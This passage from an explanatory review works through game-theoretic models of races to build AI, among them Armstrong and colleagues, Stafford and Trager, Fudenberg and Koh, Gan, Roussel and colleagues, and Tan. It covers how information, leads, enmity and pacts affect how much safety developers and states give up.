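The cube in the printed condition should be a square. When μ is at least e + 1, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give a risk of (e + 1)²/3μ² with private information and e/μ − e²/3μ² with public information, so the public risk is higher when 3eμ > (e + 1)² + e². At e = 1, the printed condition requires μ to be above 3, but in the founding model public information is already riskier at μ = 2. The same cube appears in the 2022 draft and in a manuscript from August 2023, so it is not a typesetting error.

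The plotted case satisfies neither version of the condition, because 1.44 is less than e + 1. Without luck, the original formulas give a risk of 49.5 percent for this case in both scenarios. The extra risk from public information above m = 6 must therefore fall back to almost zero as m continues to rise.

The private-information formula has a more serious problem. In the contest function, luck enters only after both states have chosen their safety levels. The proof in the 2022 draft instead adds luck to a rival's capability and has the rival choose its safety level based on the total, as if it could know its luck in advance. A luckier rival therefore chooses more safety. When e = 0.9, the extra safety uses up about half of any capability advantage, so this step also removes about half of the luck. The published article has the same formula.

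The formula therefore does not quite give an equilibrium of the race that the article describes. At m = 4, it assigns a safety level of 0.53 to a state of average capability. If its rivals follow the formula, that state can expect a payoff of about 0.307 at this level, but about 0.311 if it raises its safety to 0.65. Solving the game with luck added after the states choose their safety levels gives a risk under private information of roughly 23 percent at m = 4 and a little under 40 percent at m = 7. Both are below the public-information figures of 31 and 47 percent, which do not depend on the faulty step.

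If this is right, private information is safer on both sides of m = 6, and safety recovers faster under it as luck grows. The plotted case then doesn't support the claim that openness becomes safer in less decisive races. Openness can still be safer in other cases, as it was in the founding model with e = 0.5 and μ = 1. The two effects of revealing capabilities also still hold, as does the finding that a visible lead makes the leader more careful. But a policy on disclosing capabilities should not rest on a threshold of m = 6.

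### When the loser's safety also counts

So far, only the winner's technology can cause a disaster. In practice a state may run several dangerous tests before anyone wins, so Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider a race in which both states contribute to the risk. Overall safety is then

γ × the winner's safety + (1 − γ) × the loser's safety

where γ runs from 1 (only the winner matters) down to 0.5 (both matter equally).

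Risk rises in all three information scenarios as the loser's share grows. When neither state knows any capability, each multiplies its previous safety level by γ + (1 − γ)(1 − e). With e = 0.9 and γ = 0.5, this factor is 0.55. For μ = 1.44, risk rises from about 1 percent to about 46 percent at m = 5, and from 11 percent to 51 percent at m = 10. Two equal rivals with public information also multiply their safety levels by this factor.

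Part of the reason is that safety becomes a public good, which benefits everyone no matter who provides it. When γ is 0.5, a state that gives up some speed for safety gets only half of the benefit if it wins, and the other half helps its rival if the rival wins. Each state therefore leaves more of the safety work to the other. The loser is also usually the weaker and less careful state, so giving its choices more weight raises the risk directly.

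Private information also changes which states are most dangerous. If enmity is below 1, a weak state that expects to lose has a reason to be careful, because its own safety affects whether it survives its rival's victory. The most dangerous states are then those of moderately high capability, which win more often than weak ones.

For AI, Emery and colleagues think γ depends on how suddenly the decisive advance comes. If one developer finds a new algorithm while the others are running weaker, fairly safe systems, nearly all the risk comes from the winner. If progress is gradual, the laggards will also have powerful systems by the time the race ends, and γ will be closer to 0.5. In that case, a careful developer with a comfortable lead cannot make the race safe by itself, and safety rules would have to bind the laggards too.

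Rivals do not share safety research in this extension, although the article calls it "safety sharing". The model in *The IAEA Solution* is closer to that idea, because a leader shares other technical discoveries with a laggard that agrees not to pursue a dangerous technology.

### Bitter rivals and careless ones

More enmity does not make states more careful in any of the scenarios. Emery-Xu and colleagues say enmity may be high either because the states are already hostile or because the technology is so powerful that losing would threaten even a state with no grudge. Two bitter rivals developing a slightly better tank have little reason to cut corners on safety, because the loser would not be much worse off.

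Decisiveness makes enmity more dangerous. Under public information, two equal rivals take full care as long as enmity (e) is no more than 2/m, where m is decisiveness. That limit is 0.4 at m = 5 and 0.2 at m = 10. If the loser's safety also counts, the limit is even lower.

States may also differ in how much they mind a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues assume that democracies mind more than autocracies, because democracies take more care to avoid military casualties. A state that minds less cuts more corners, and its rival then cuts some too to keep up. A democracy is therefore less careful when racing an autocracy than when racing another democracy. Inferring attitudes to laboratory disasters from attitudes to battlefield casualties is speculative, but the same result holds for any two rivals who differ in how much they mind a disaster, including companies.

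### How decisive is the race to build AI?

Emery and colleagues link decisiveness to how researchers find new ideas. Decisiveness is low if nobody knows which algorithms lead to transformative AI (AI powerful enough to reshape society), because researchers have to search widely and a weaker team may get there first. It is high if developers can reach the goal by running known algorithms on more computing power, because the developer with the most resources can then be fairly sure of winning. It would be higher still if everyone expected the crucial abilities to appear suddenly at a certain scale.

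Oddly, this implies that random breakthroughs may be safer than steady, predictable progress, because developers gain less by cutting corners when luck decides the race. But Emery and colleagues note that their model assumes developers always know what makes AI safe. If nobody knows how to build the technology, developers may not know how to make it safe either.

The August 2023 manuscript includes a passage on uncertainty that the published article leaves out. A state that dislikes risk will invest less in safety if it is unsure how well the investment will work, which makes the race more dangerous. The passage also questions the assumption that each extra unit of safety reduces performance by the same amount. If the first precautions reduce performance only slightly and the last ones reduce it a lot, a state could take many of them with little effect on its position.

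Emery-Xu and colleagues say that m is difficult to quantify, and they do not estimate it for AI. One difficulty is that m depends on the scale used for safety. A performance lead of 1 is everything a developer could gain by going from full care to none, so measuring m requires some idea of how much performance a developer would lose by taking full care. It would be more practical to ask how often a developer that gave up a fifth of its safety would beat an otherwise equal rival that gave up none, which forecasters could at least attempt to estimate for the leading AI developers. In the model, this happens 60 percent of the time at m = 2, 77 percent at m = 6 and 98 percent at m = 20.

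*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* uses the same kind of contest function but represents luck directly as technological uncertainty, σ, the inverse of decisiveness. σ is again an input to the model. The advantage from racing against a rival that pauses is (1 − s)/σ, so halving σ doubles this advantage.

As a substitute for measuring how decisive a race is, Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest looking at how quickly states expect to make progress and how certain they are about the main technical facts. They use this to argue that the race for the atomic bomb became more decisive as scientists learned what a bomb would require. Certainty about the technical facts seems a reasonable guide, but speed is a weaker one, because progress could be very fast while the winner remained hard to predict.

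Rivals' beliefs about decisiveness also matter, even if they are wrong. A state that thinks luck will settle the race may still cut safety if it expects its rival to disagree and cut first. Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore warn that unfounded hype about rapid and certain progress could make a race more dangerous. They also expect decisiveness to change during a race, although their model holds it fixed. If decisiveness rises as the technology gets closer, a leader that is only slightly ahead will have more reason to cut safety towards the end, even if its lead stays the same.

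## Models in which the gap changes over time

In the models described so far, the lead is fixed before anyone chooses a safety level, so a leader can give up part of it for safety and know how much remains. In a longer race, a leader that slows down may lose its lead permanently, and a laggard that waits may learn enough to catch up. Large leads seem less reassuring in models that allow for this. In one, a laggard can become more careful when it catches up, and in another, the leader stops holding back once its lead passes a certain size.

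### Deploying now or waiting to learn

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states competing to be the first to use a dangerous technology, such as an AI weapon. The full paper is a preliminary draft, but the Centre for the Governance of AI, the research institute that hosts it, gives the same main findings in its public abstract.

Each state has one of three levels of knowledge, and after every round it has a fixed chance of moving up a level. The lead is the difference between the two states' levels. In each round, a state either waits or deploys the technology. If it deploys, it can use the strongest version it knows how to build, or a weaker one that it understands better. The stronger version is more likely to win the race and more likely to cause a disaster. A state that reaches the third level has mastered the technology and can win without risk. As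 before, a disaster lowers each state's payoff by 1, and losing the race without a disaster lowers the loser's payoff by the enmity, e.

Suppose, for example, that the leader is at level two, the laggard is at level one, and both learn so slowly that the race will almost certainly end before either moves up. Both can deploy a basic version, and each attempt with it has a 50 percent chance of ending the race. The leader understands this version well, so each of its attempts has a 48 percent chance of winning and a 2 percent chance of causing a disaster. The basic version is the most advanced one the laggard can build, so each of its attempts has a 30 percent chance of winning and a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster.

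If the laggard stays out, the leader keeps trying until one of its attempts ends the race, and the overall risk of disaster is 4 percent (2 out of 50). The laggard's expected loss is then 0.04 + 0.96e. If the laggard makes attempts too, each state is equally likely to end the race. The risk of disaster rises to 22 percent, but the laggard now loses the race without a disaster only 48 percent of the time, so its expected loss is 0.22 + 0.48e. The laggard therefore does better by making attempts when e is above 0.375.

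The leader can also deploy an advanced version, which gets the first try in each round. Suppose it has a 50 percent chance of winning and a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster. The results are then:

| Enmity (e) | Laggard's choice | Leader's choice | Risk with a laggard | Risk if the laggard catches up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0.3** | Stay out | Basic version | 4% | 4% |
| **0.4** | Gamble | Basic version | 22% | 4% |
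| **0.5** | Gamble | Advanced version | 31% | 4% |

A laggard that catches up can use the basic version at a tenth of the risk, so it no longer has to choose between taking a high risk and losing the race. When e is 0.5, the leader takes more risk as well, because finishing quickly gives the laggard fewer chances to win or cause a disaster.

The last column applies if the two states settle on the safer of two equilibria. If each expected the other to use the advanced version, both would use it, and the risk would be about 29 percent. Stafford and colleagues always compare the least dangerous equilibria, so their results describe rivals who manage to coordinate.

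At e = 0.3 the risk in the table is the same whether or not the laggard catches up, but only because learning is so slow. With a little more learning, the risk is slightly lower if the laggard doesn't catch up. Only one state is then making attempts, so the race lasts longer and there is a better chance that someone masters the technology first.

Stafford and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions on risk and the speed of learning, whether a race with a laggard is more dangerous than a level race depends on enmity multiplied by the chance that an attempt with the basic version ends the race. If this product is high, the race with a laggard is more dangerous. If it is lower, the level race is more dangerous, and if it is very low, neither state deploys anything until it can do so safely.

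The most dangerous rival is therefore a state that is behind but has technology that might work, because a state with no usable technology gives up and a state that is level can be careful. In the original model with public information, by contrast, a reckless laggard is dangerous only through its effect on the leader.

Stafford and colleagues consider whether other countries should help a dangerous laggard catch up, or help the leader get so far ahead that the laggard gives up. They warn against treating either as general advice and suggest that reducing enmity may work better. Less enmity never raises the risk in their model, whereas helping a weak laggard part of the way could turn it into a capable one that gambles.

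The main results hold under several changes to the model, including more than two states, disasters that harm only the state that deploys, and a third level of knowledge that is no longer safe. But states in the model cannot spend more to learn faster, and with only three levels of knowledge, a laggard that catches up always ties with the leader. The laggard's chance of winning with a given version doesn't depend on how far ahead the leader is. If a big enough lead ended the race, the authors would expect the most corner-cutting just before the laggard gave up.

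### How safer technology can raise the risk

The same model shows how better safety research can backfire. Stafford and colleagues plot a case with e = 0.3, a laggard one level behind, and a 25 percent chance of learning in each round. They then vary the risk that a state takes when it deploys the strongest version it can build. Working through their rules for four values gives these results:

| Risk per attempt with the strongest version | What the states do before either masters the technology | Overall risk of disaster |
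|---|---|---|
| **22%** | Wait, then use a weaker version if they draw level | 4% |
| **19%** | The leader uses a weaker version, and both use their strongest if they draw level | 10% |
| **16%** | Both use their strongest version at once | 17% |
| **6%** | Both use their strongest version at once | 6% |

An improvement that cuts the risk per attempt from 22 to 16 percent therefore makes the race about four times as dangerous. Even at 6 percent, the race is more dangerous than at 22 percent, when nobody used the strongest version. This is an extreme form of risk compensation, in which people respond to a safer technology by using it more dangerously.

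Safety improvements reliably help when states are already using their strongest versions of the technology, which is more likely when enmity is high. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers might sometimes hold back small safety advances until they can offer a large one, or make a weaker version safer so that states choose it over a stronger one. They do not conclude that safety research is generally harmful. In their model, it can do harm only if states are avoiding a dangerous option because of its risk, and outsiders would find it difficult to know whether that is the reason.

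### Racing and pacing

Fudenberg and Koh study a race with no finish line. Two firms earn profits continuously, and each chooses a development speed between 0 and 1, which it can change at any time. A safety threshold, which stands for the capability that current safety research and institutions can handle, rises at a fixed speed g, between 0 and 1. There is no danger while both firms are at or below the threshold. If either goes above it, a disaster may occur and permanently end both firms' profits. The rate at which this happens, the hazard λ, depends on how far the leader is above the threshold. A leader that pauses there remains in danger until the threshold catches up.

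A firm's profit rises by α for each unit of its own capability and falls by β for each unit of its rival's. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more when both advance equally. They discount future profits at rate r.

A firm can race (move at speed 1) or pace (move at speed g, which keeps its capability on the threshold). The paper examines two kinds of equilibrium. In the racing equilibrium, both firms always race. In the pacing equilibrium, the laggard races until it draws level, and then both pace, unless they are already too far above the threshold. Only the leader's capability creates danger, so the laggard gains nothing by holding back while it is behind. The leader knows what the laggard will do and chooses its best response.

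Suppose first that both firms are at the threshold and that the hazard above it is constant. If both race instead of pacing, each firm's speed rises by 1 − g and its profit growth rate rises by (1 − g)(α − β). When the hazard is below that increase in the growth rate, racing is worth the danger even if the rival races too.

A firm that slows down alone gives up more. Its own growth falls by (1 − g)α, and it gets no relief from the rival, which is still racing. If the hazard is above (1 − g)α, the firm is better off slowing down anyway. This gives three regions:

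| Hazard | Which equilibria exist |
|---|---|
| **Below (1 − g)(α − β)** | Racing only |
| **Between the two cutoffs** | Racing and pacing |
| **Above (1 − g)α** | Pacing only |

If the hazard rises with distance from the threshold, Fudenberg and Koh replace it with an effective hazard, the constant rate that would make racing from the threshold equally valuable. The cutoffs then stay the same.

In the middle region, both firms prefer pacing, but they may still race because each expects the other to. Faster safety progress favours pacing. With α = 2 and β = 1, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1 when g is 0.5, but only 0.1 and 0.2 when g is 0.9. More patient firms are at least as willing to pace as less patient ones, because a race may be most dangerous in its later stages.

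β measures how much one firm's progress hurts the other, so it is the closest parameter in this model to enmity. Yet a higher β makes pacing easier to sustain, a benefit that enmity does not have in the static models. If most of what a firm gains by advancing comes at its rival's expense, the two firms gain little by advancing together, so they lose little by slowing down together.

### When a larger lead reduces restraint

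For a firm that is ahead, pacing means letting its rival catch up. The following calculation, which uses Fudenberg and Koh's formulas, shows that whether this is worthwhile depends on the size of the lead.

One of the paper's examples uses α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = 0.5. With these values and a constant hazard of 0.9, the model is in the middle region. The leader starts on the safety threshold, and its rival will race until it is level with the leader and then pace.

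If the leader races, it keeps its lead and its profits grow at a rate of 1, or 0.1 after subtracting the hazard. Its payoff per unit of its current profit rate is 1/(3 − 0.1), or about 0.345, whatever the size of its lead.

If the leader paces, its own progress adds exactly as much to its profits as the rival's takes away, so they stay flat until the rival draws level. This takes Δ/0.5 units of time. After that, both firms pace, and their profits grow safely at a rate of 0.5. If the rival never caught up, the leader's payoff would be 1/3. If the rival were already level, it would be 1/2.5, or 0.4. For a lead of Δ it is

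1/3 + (0.4 − 1/3) × exp(−6Δ)

This gives:

| Lead (Δ) | Leader's profit relative to the laggard's | Payoff from pacing | Payoff from racing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0.10** | 1.3 times | 0.370 | 0.345 | Pace |
| **0.20** | 1.8 times | 0.353 | 0.345 | Pace |
| **0.30** | 2.5 times | 0.344 | 0.345 | Race |
| **0.40** | 3.3 times | 0.339 | 0.345 | Race |

The leader is willing to lose its lead only if that lead is below about 0.293, because it then soon reaches the period when both firms pace. With a larger lead, this reward for restraint is too far in the future.

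In the founding model, a larger visible lead makes the leader more careful, because it can give up any part of the lead it does not need to win. In this model, every part of the lead is profitable, and a leader that slows down eventually loses all of it because the laggard keeps racing. If the laggard could be held to the same speed g while it was behind, the leader would keep its advantage and earn 0.4 by pacing, however large or small its lead. *The IAEA Solution* examines a pact that restrains a laggard in return for other technology.

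The size of the danger matters too. In the same example, the largest lead at which the leader still paces changes with the hazard as follows:

| Hazard | Largest lead at which the leader paces |
|---|---|
| **0.6** | 0.04 |
| **0.7** | 0.10 |
| **0.8** | 0.17 |
| **0.9** | 0.29 |
| **0.99** | 0.68 |
| **1 or more** | Any lead |

Once the hazard reaches the upper cutoff of 1, it cancels all the growth the leader would get by racing. Racing is then worth at most 1/3, while pacing is always worth slightly more than 1/3, even if the rival will take a very long time to catch up. So a lead reduces restraint only when the hazard is moderate.

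The leader's choice also depends on what it expects the rival to do later. With a lead of 0.10, pacing is worth 0.370 if the rival will pace once it catches up, but only about 0.340 if the rival will race regardless. If the leader paces in the second case, it gives up its lead for a short period of safety, and it would do better to race from the start.

Restraint also has to begin early. In this example, two level firms above the safety threshold pause only if they have overshot it by less than about 0.06. Beyond that, they would lose more by waiting for safety to catch up than they would gain from being safe. When the hazard rises with distance, a leader may also race for a while before it pauses.

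If firms discount the future at 50 percent a year, one unit of time in the example is six years and the hazard is 15 percent a year. The lead of 0.293 is then worth about 21 months of full-speed development, and a racing laggard would need about three and a half years to close it. A leader only a few months ahead would therefore pace, provided it trusted its rival to do the same.

These durations depend on the assumed discount rate and are not estimates for real companies. The model requires firms to discount future profits faster than those profits would grow if both firms raced. If profits would double every year, a firm would have to value a dollar next year at less than half a dollar today. The firms also count only their own lost profits as the cost of a disaster. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to support if the firms cared about the harm to everyone else.

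So far, each firm's choice has depended only on the current capabilities and the threshold. If firms can also respond to past behaviour, two firms that start level at the threshold can sustain pacing by threatening to race forever after any breach. If the hazard never exceeds the upper cutoff, this threat works if and only if pacing together is worth at least as much as racing together. In some cases, both firms can do better still by taking turns to move ahead. Pacing is harder to sustain if firms can hide their progress.

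### When the size of the disaster makes no difference

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a bleaker conclusion, that developers race however large the catastrophe would be. In this model, deploying AGI is irreversible, and each developer wants to do it before its rival. A catastrophe would harm the winner and the loser equally, so it cancels out when a developer compares deploying first with letting its rival do so. The usual advice to delay a risky investment does not apply, because a developer that stays out is still exposed to the danger.

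The two results differ because of what a developer thinks its restraint would achieve. If a rival will soon take the same risk anyway, restraint achieves little. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader that stays on the threshold keeps both firms safe for as long as it remains ahead, and its rival may then pace as well. A large lead extends this safe period, so the leader can achieve more by holding back, though the lead may also make it less willing to do so.

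### Putting numbers on a race

Unlike these models, Gan estimates how much faster competing AI developers go than they would under a common rule. The estimate is for an illustrative scenario with three equal labs over the 18-month period described earlier, which ends with AI that surpasses human scientists.

Several of the inputs come from the AI Futures Project, including the three companies and a 75 percent chance of catastrophe if every lab goes at full speed. The labs' stock of chips doubles every six months. AI also speeds up research, so the second half of the progress happens in about the last 3 of the 18 months, and three-quarters of the danger falls in those months. Safety research builds up knowledge, and a year of it at the baseline rate cuts the danger at every later stage to 36 percent of what it would otherwise be.

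Half of the industry's value at the end is a prize for the commercial leader. Each month of head start raises a lab's odds of beating a given rival by about 8 percent, and a full year multiplies them by 2.5. This is the model's measure of decisiveness. Gan sets it so that competing labs choose to spend half their computing power on capability research, which means that the speed of the race is an assumption. The results show what would change that speed:

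| Situation | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Three competing labs** | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| **Each lab counts all the danger its own research adds** | 3.1% | about 37 months | 33% |
| **Speed does not affect who wins the prize** | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| **One rule for all labs** | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
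| **One rule, with at most 12 months' delay** | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

(The 37 months come from applying the paper's formula for arrival dates.)

The common rule that maximises the labs' combined payoff nearly stops capability research at first, while safety research continues and chips accumulate. This payoff does not include harm to anyone else. Limiting the delay to a year loses most of the benefit.

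Labs go faster than they would under the common rule because they are competing for the prize and because each lab counts only a third of the danger its research adds. Removing the contest first closes 91 percent of the gap in risk between competition and the common rule. If labs already count all the danger they add, removing the contest closes only the last 39 percent. The two figures differ because each cause strengthens the other's effect. Gan averages them and attributes 65 percent of the gap to the contest.

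If one lab alone cuts the share of its computing power spent on research to 0.06 percent, the other two cut theirs only from 50 to 35 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent. This is about a quarter of the reduction that the same limit would achieve if it bound all three labs.

More competitors would also make the race faster and catastrophe more likely. Two labs would take about 28 months, with a 53 percent chance of catastrophe, while four or five would take under 15 months, with an 81 percent chance. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, no lab could get ahead and all of them would slow to the coordinated pace. Real open-source releases would have only part of this effect, because they come with delays and labs keep some research private.

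In Gan's model, better safety research lowers the chance of catastrophe, but labs respond by racing faster, which reduces the benefit. If safety research became 25 percent more productive and the labs kept their speed, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 63 percent. Because the labs increase the share of computing power they devote to capability research from 50 to 61 percent, it falls only to 66 percent. Across the improvements Gan tests, faster racing cancels between about a quarter and a third of the gain. The reversal that Stafford and colleagues found doesn't occur, perhaps because the labs in Gan's model are already racing and adjust their speed gradually, whereas the states in the Stafford model could switch from not using a dangerous technology to using it.

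The figures depend heavily on the assumed 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed. When Gan assumes 25 percent instead, the common rule reduces the chance to 3.8 percent, and the contest accounts for 44 percent of the gap on average instead of 65 percent. If the chance at full speed is below about 11.8 percent, no level of decisiveness makes competing labs settle on the assumed research share. The paper cites surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of only 5 to 10 percent, although those estimates do not assume a race at full speed.

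All three labs start level, so the paper has no result for a leader, but one can be calculated from its contest formula. A lab that is level with its rivals accepts another month's delay only if the delay reduces the total hazard by at least 0.083. If the two rivals are level with each other and their arrival dates do not change, this threshold falls to about 0.070 for a lab one year ahead of them and about 0.046 for a lab two years ahead.

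In this contest, a larger lead makes a leader somewhat more willing to slow down, because it is already likely to win and another month of lead adds less to its chances. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, another unit of lead always raises profits by the same percentage, so a leader always wants a larger lead. Which model is more realistic depends partly on whether AI companies are competing for a single prize or for profits that keep growing with their lead. The calculation from Gan's formula also leaves out how rivals would respond, because each lab in the model fixes its research share at the start.

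## Models in which states can pause or make a pact

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence (AI that far surpasses people at almost all economically relevant work) until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely. Critics object that no state would stop, because stopping would hand the advantage to its rival. Models in which states can stop partly support both sides. In these models, a state with a large lead is often willing to pause, but the state behind it may not be. A leader that is very far ahead may also see no need to offer the other state a deal.

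### Racing or pausing

Edward Roussel and six colleagues, two of them affiliated with the institute, examine the critics' objection in the preprint *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* In their model, two states each choose to race, with a safety level of 0.85, or pause, with a safety level of 1. Racing adds 0.15 to a state's performance, but if a racing state wins, there is a 15 percent chance of disaster.

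A state receives 1 if it wins without a disaster and 1 − W if it loses without one, where W is the winner's advantage and has the same role as enmity. If there is a disaster, each state loses C. Unlike in the founding model, this loss can be larger than everything a state would gain by winning.

Pausing in this model is a slower and safer way to finish the race. Even if both states pause, one of them still wins safely, so the only disadvantage of pausing is being slower than a rival that races. A real moratorium would also delay the benefits. Roussel and colleagues describe σ, their measure of luck, as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible at all, but in their equations one state always wins.

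The appendix gives four thresholds for C, two for each state. For the values used here, two of them are enough to settle the outcome. Let P be the leader's chance of winning when both states make the same choice, and let B be (1 − s)/σ, with s = 0.85. The laggard will pause in response to a pause if

C ≥ W(1 − exp(−B))P/(1 − s) − 1

and the leader will race in response to racing if

C < sW(exp(B) − 1)(1 − P)/(1 − s) − 1

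Together, these conditions give four possible outcomes:

| | If the laggard races, the leader pauses | If the laggard races, the leader races |
|---|---|---|
| **If the leader pauses, the laggard pauses** | Both pause | Both pausing and both racing are stable |
| **If the leader pauses, the laggard races** | The leader pauses and the laggard races | Both race |

In the paper's main case, W = 1 and σ = 0.1, so B is 1.5. If the lead (Δ) is only 0.02, the leader wins 55 percent of the time when both make the same choice. The laggard will then join a pause if C is at least 0.777 × 0.55/0.15 − 1, or about 1.8. If the laggard races, the leader will race too if C is below about 7.9. If the lead is 0.3, the leader wins 95 percent of the time when both make the same choice. It then pauses whatever the laggard does, even if C is zero, but the laggard joins the pause only if C is at least 3.9.

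| Cost of a disaster (C) | Lead of 0.02 | Lead of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| **Below 1.8** | Both race (15% risk) | Only the laggard races (2.7% risk) |
| **1.8 to 3.9** | Both pause (no risk) or both race (15%) | Only the laggard races (2.7%) |
| **3.9 to 7.9** | Both pause (no risk) or both race (15%) | Both pause (no risk) |
| **Above 7.9** | Both pause (no risk) | Both pause (no risk) |

The wide gap rules out the worst outcome, but when C is between 1.8 and 3.9, it also rules out the best one. The laggard gambles, as in the model of Stafford and colleagues, because it will almost certainly lose if both states pause. The leader stays careful because it can already expect to win, and racing would add danger.

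An intermediate lead can be worse for safety than a small or large one. When C is 2, two states within about 0.03 of each other could agree to pause. If the lead is between 0.03 and 0.17, both race, because the laggard is no longer willing to pause and the leader isn't far enough ahead to pause without it. Above 0.17, the leader pauses alone.

### How much depends on the 15 percent

Roussel and colleagues base the 15 percent on surveys of experts. They cite median forecasts of about a 5 percent chance of human extinction, and a survey of more than 2,700 researchers in which 38 to 51 percent saw at least a 10 percent chance of a disaster on that scale. These surveys don't compare the risk from racing with the risk from pausing.

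The same number also determines how much speed a state gains by racing, although a small risk could bring a large gain in speed, or a large risk a small gain. The next table shows how large C must be for both states pausing to be a stable outcome. In the middle column, the risk and the speed gain change together, as in the paper's formulas, while in the last column only the risk changes.

| Risk if a racing state wins | Speed gain equal to the risk: lead of 0.02, lead of 0.3 | Speed gain fixed at 0.15: lead of 0.02, lead of 0.3 |
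|---|---|---|
| **5%** | 3.3, 6.5 | 7.5, 13.8 |
| **15%** | 1.8, 3.9 | 1.8, 3.9 |
| **30%** | 0.7, 2.0 | 0.4, 1.5 |

A wider gap makes a joint pause harder in every row, whatever the risk, but whether a pause is realistic depends heavily on the assumed 15 percent risk. With the speed gain fixed, a nearly equal rival that puts the risk at 5 percent would agree to pause only if it considered a disaster about four times as bad, relative to winning, as a rival that puts it at 15 percent would need to. At a risk of 1 percent, C would have to be about 42. That might not be absurd if disaster means human extinction, but a government that thinks of disaster as a serious setback would race.

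Lowering W or raising σ also makes a pause easier. For the nearly equal pair, reducing W from 1 to 0.7 lowers the required C from 1.8 to 1.0, and doubling σ to 0.2 lowers it to 0.8.

Roussel and colleagues also expect states to pause more readily if they are unsure of the gap, but leave this for later work. Their formulas support the idea in at least one case. Suppose both states know that one of them leads by 0.3, but neither knows which. Both will pause if C is above about 0.2, whereas C must be above 3.9 if they know who is ahead. Racing against a rival that pauses would raise a state's chance of winning only from 50 to 59 percent, and might add danger to a race the state was already winning. The founding model has the same information hazard.

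The preprint ends by claiming that governments may be getting closer to a moratorium because they see a loss of control as more costly than before. Its evidence includes open letters, opinion polls, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in 2023 and the AI safety institutes that followed. These show that more people are worried, but C measures the cost of disaster relative to the value of winning. If stronger AI makes governments both more afraid of disaster and more eager to win, C may not rise.

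### Sharing knowledge in return for restraint

If a distant laggard won't pause otherwise, the leader could offer it an incentive. *The IAEA Solution*, a 2022 draft by Eoghan Stafford and Robert Trager, models a pact in which the laggard stops trying to build transformative AI and the leader gives it other technical knowledge in return. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps states with civilian nuclear power and checks that they are not building weapons. The main result, according to the public abstract, is that when preeminence is very valuable, rivals can avoid a race only if the gap between them is neither too large nor too small.

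In each round of this model, a state chooses whether to do research, but it does not choose a safety level. Doing research reduces its payoff by 1. Research may produce a discovery, and it may also cause an accident that harms both states. The two states split the benefits of what both know, while the leader keeps all the benefits of what it alone knows. Eventually one discovery turns out to be transformative, and from then on the winner gains and the loser suffers in every round.

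Under the pact, only the leader does research, so there are fewer accidents. Each time it makes a discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, which keeps the gap constant. If the leader withholds a discovery or the laggard does any research, the pact ends for good.

In one of the paper's examples, a state that does research has a 40 percent chance of a discovery in each round, and each discovery has a 10 percent chance of being the transformative one. The winner then gains 1 per round and the loser loses 4. The pact holds only if the leader is exactly two discoveries ahead.

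If the leader is only one ahead, the laggard breaks the pact. The laggard has a good chance of overtaking, and winning is worth 5 more than losing in every later round, which is more than the leader's old discoveries can make up for.

If the leader is three or more ahead, it breaks the pact itself. A discovery is worth 0.9 per round to a leader that keeps it secret and 0.45 once the laggard has it too. Withholding one therefore gains the leader 0.45 in every later round, or about 8.6 in total at the paper's discount rate. But the laggard then resumes research. If the laggard is too far behind to win, the leader loses only about 6.4 under the paper's payoffs, from extra accidents and from the laggard learning slightly faster than it would under the pact. If the laggard is close behind, the leader also risks losing the race, and this added risk is enough to make it keep the pact.

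In this example, a laggard with no hope of winning keeps going for the everyday benefits of AI. Each round of research takes 1.25 from its payoff, including its share of the harm from accidents it causes, and adds 3.4 on average, from a 40 percent chance of a discovery worth about 8.6. If the everyday benefits were small enough, a distant laggard would drop out and a wide gap would prevent the race. If accidents were harmful enough, the leader would keep sharing however far ahead it was. So the upper limit on the gap applies only when everyday AI is valuable and accidents do fairly little harm.

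Higher stakes can help states reach a pact. If the penalty for losing is 1 per round instead of 4, the laggard accepts the pact at any gap, but the leader never does, because it has too little to fear from a race. In the static models, by contrast, more enmity never makes rivals safer.

The leader can offer the laggard money or knowledge to stop racing. If it offers money, it keeps its discoveries, and the gap grows until the laggard is no longer a threat and the leader can stop paying. A laggard that foresees this may refuse the deal at the outset. If the leader shares knowledge instead, the laggard stays close enough to resume the race should the leader break its word. This pact can also survive some secret research by the laggard.

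Stafford and Trager's historical case is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. The United States and the Soviet Union first drafted a treaty that dealt only with weapons. States without nuclear weapons, including several that American intelligence thought could build a bomb within a decade, demanded and got a guarantee of access to civilian nuclear technology. This fits the model fairly well, since some of these states were close enough to a bomb to worry the superpowers, but most were not so close that they preferred to keep pursuing one.

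The case is weaker as evidence that sharing knowledge prevents proliferation. *The IAEA Solution* cites studies in which states that received civilian help were more likely to pursue weapons, though one of them also found that joining the treaty made a weapons programme less likely. One historian it cites denies that the treaty was such a bargain. The superpowers also already had the bomb, so they did not risk losing a race to build it first.

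### Deploying before a rival does

A pact has to start while the parties still have something to give up, but David Tan's *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (December 2025) models a later moment, when either of two developers could deploy AGI immediately. In this model, the size of the disaster makes no difference, a result that follows from a short calculation.

Let π be the chance that the AGI is safe, V the value of the prize, I the cost of deploying, and D what a disaster costs each developer. If the winner takes everything, the payoffs are:

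- Deploying first: πV − (1 − π)D − I
- Letting the rival deploy: −(1 − π)D

The disaster terms cancel out, so deploying first is better whenever πV is greater than I. If π is 0.8 and I is 1, a developer deploys once V passes 1.25, whether D is 20 or 2,000. But when D is 20, deploying is better than having no AGI only if V is above 6.25. If V is between 1.25 and 6.25, each developer deploys at an expected loss because it assumes that its rival will deploy otherwise. Tan calls this range the suicide region, and it grows as D rises.

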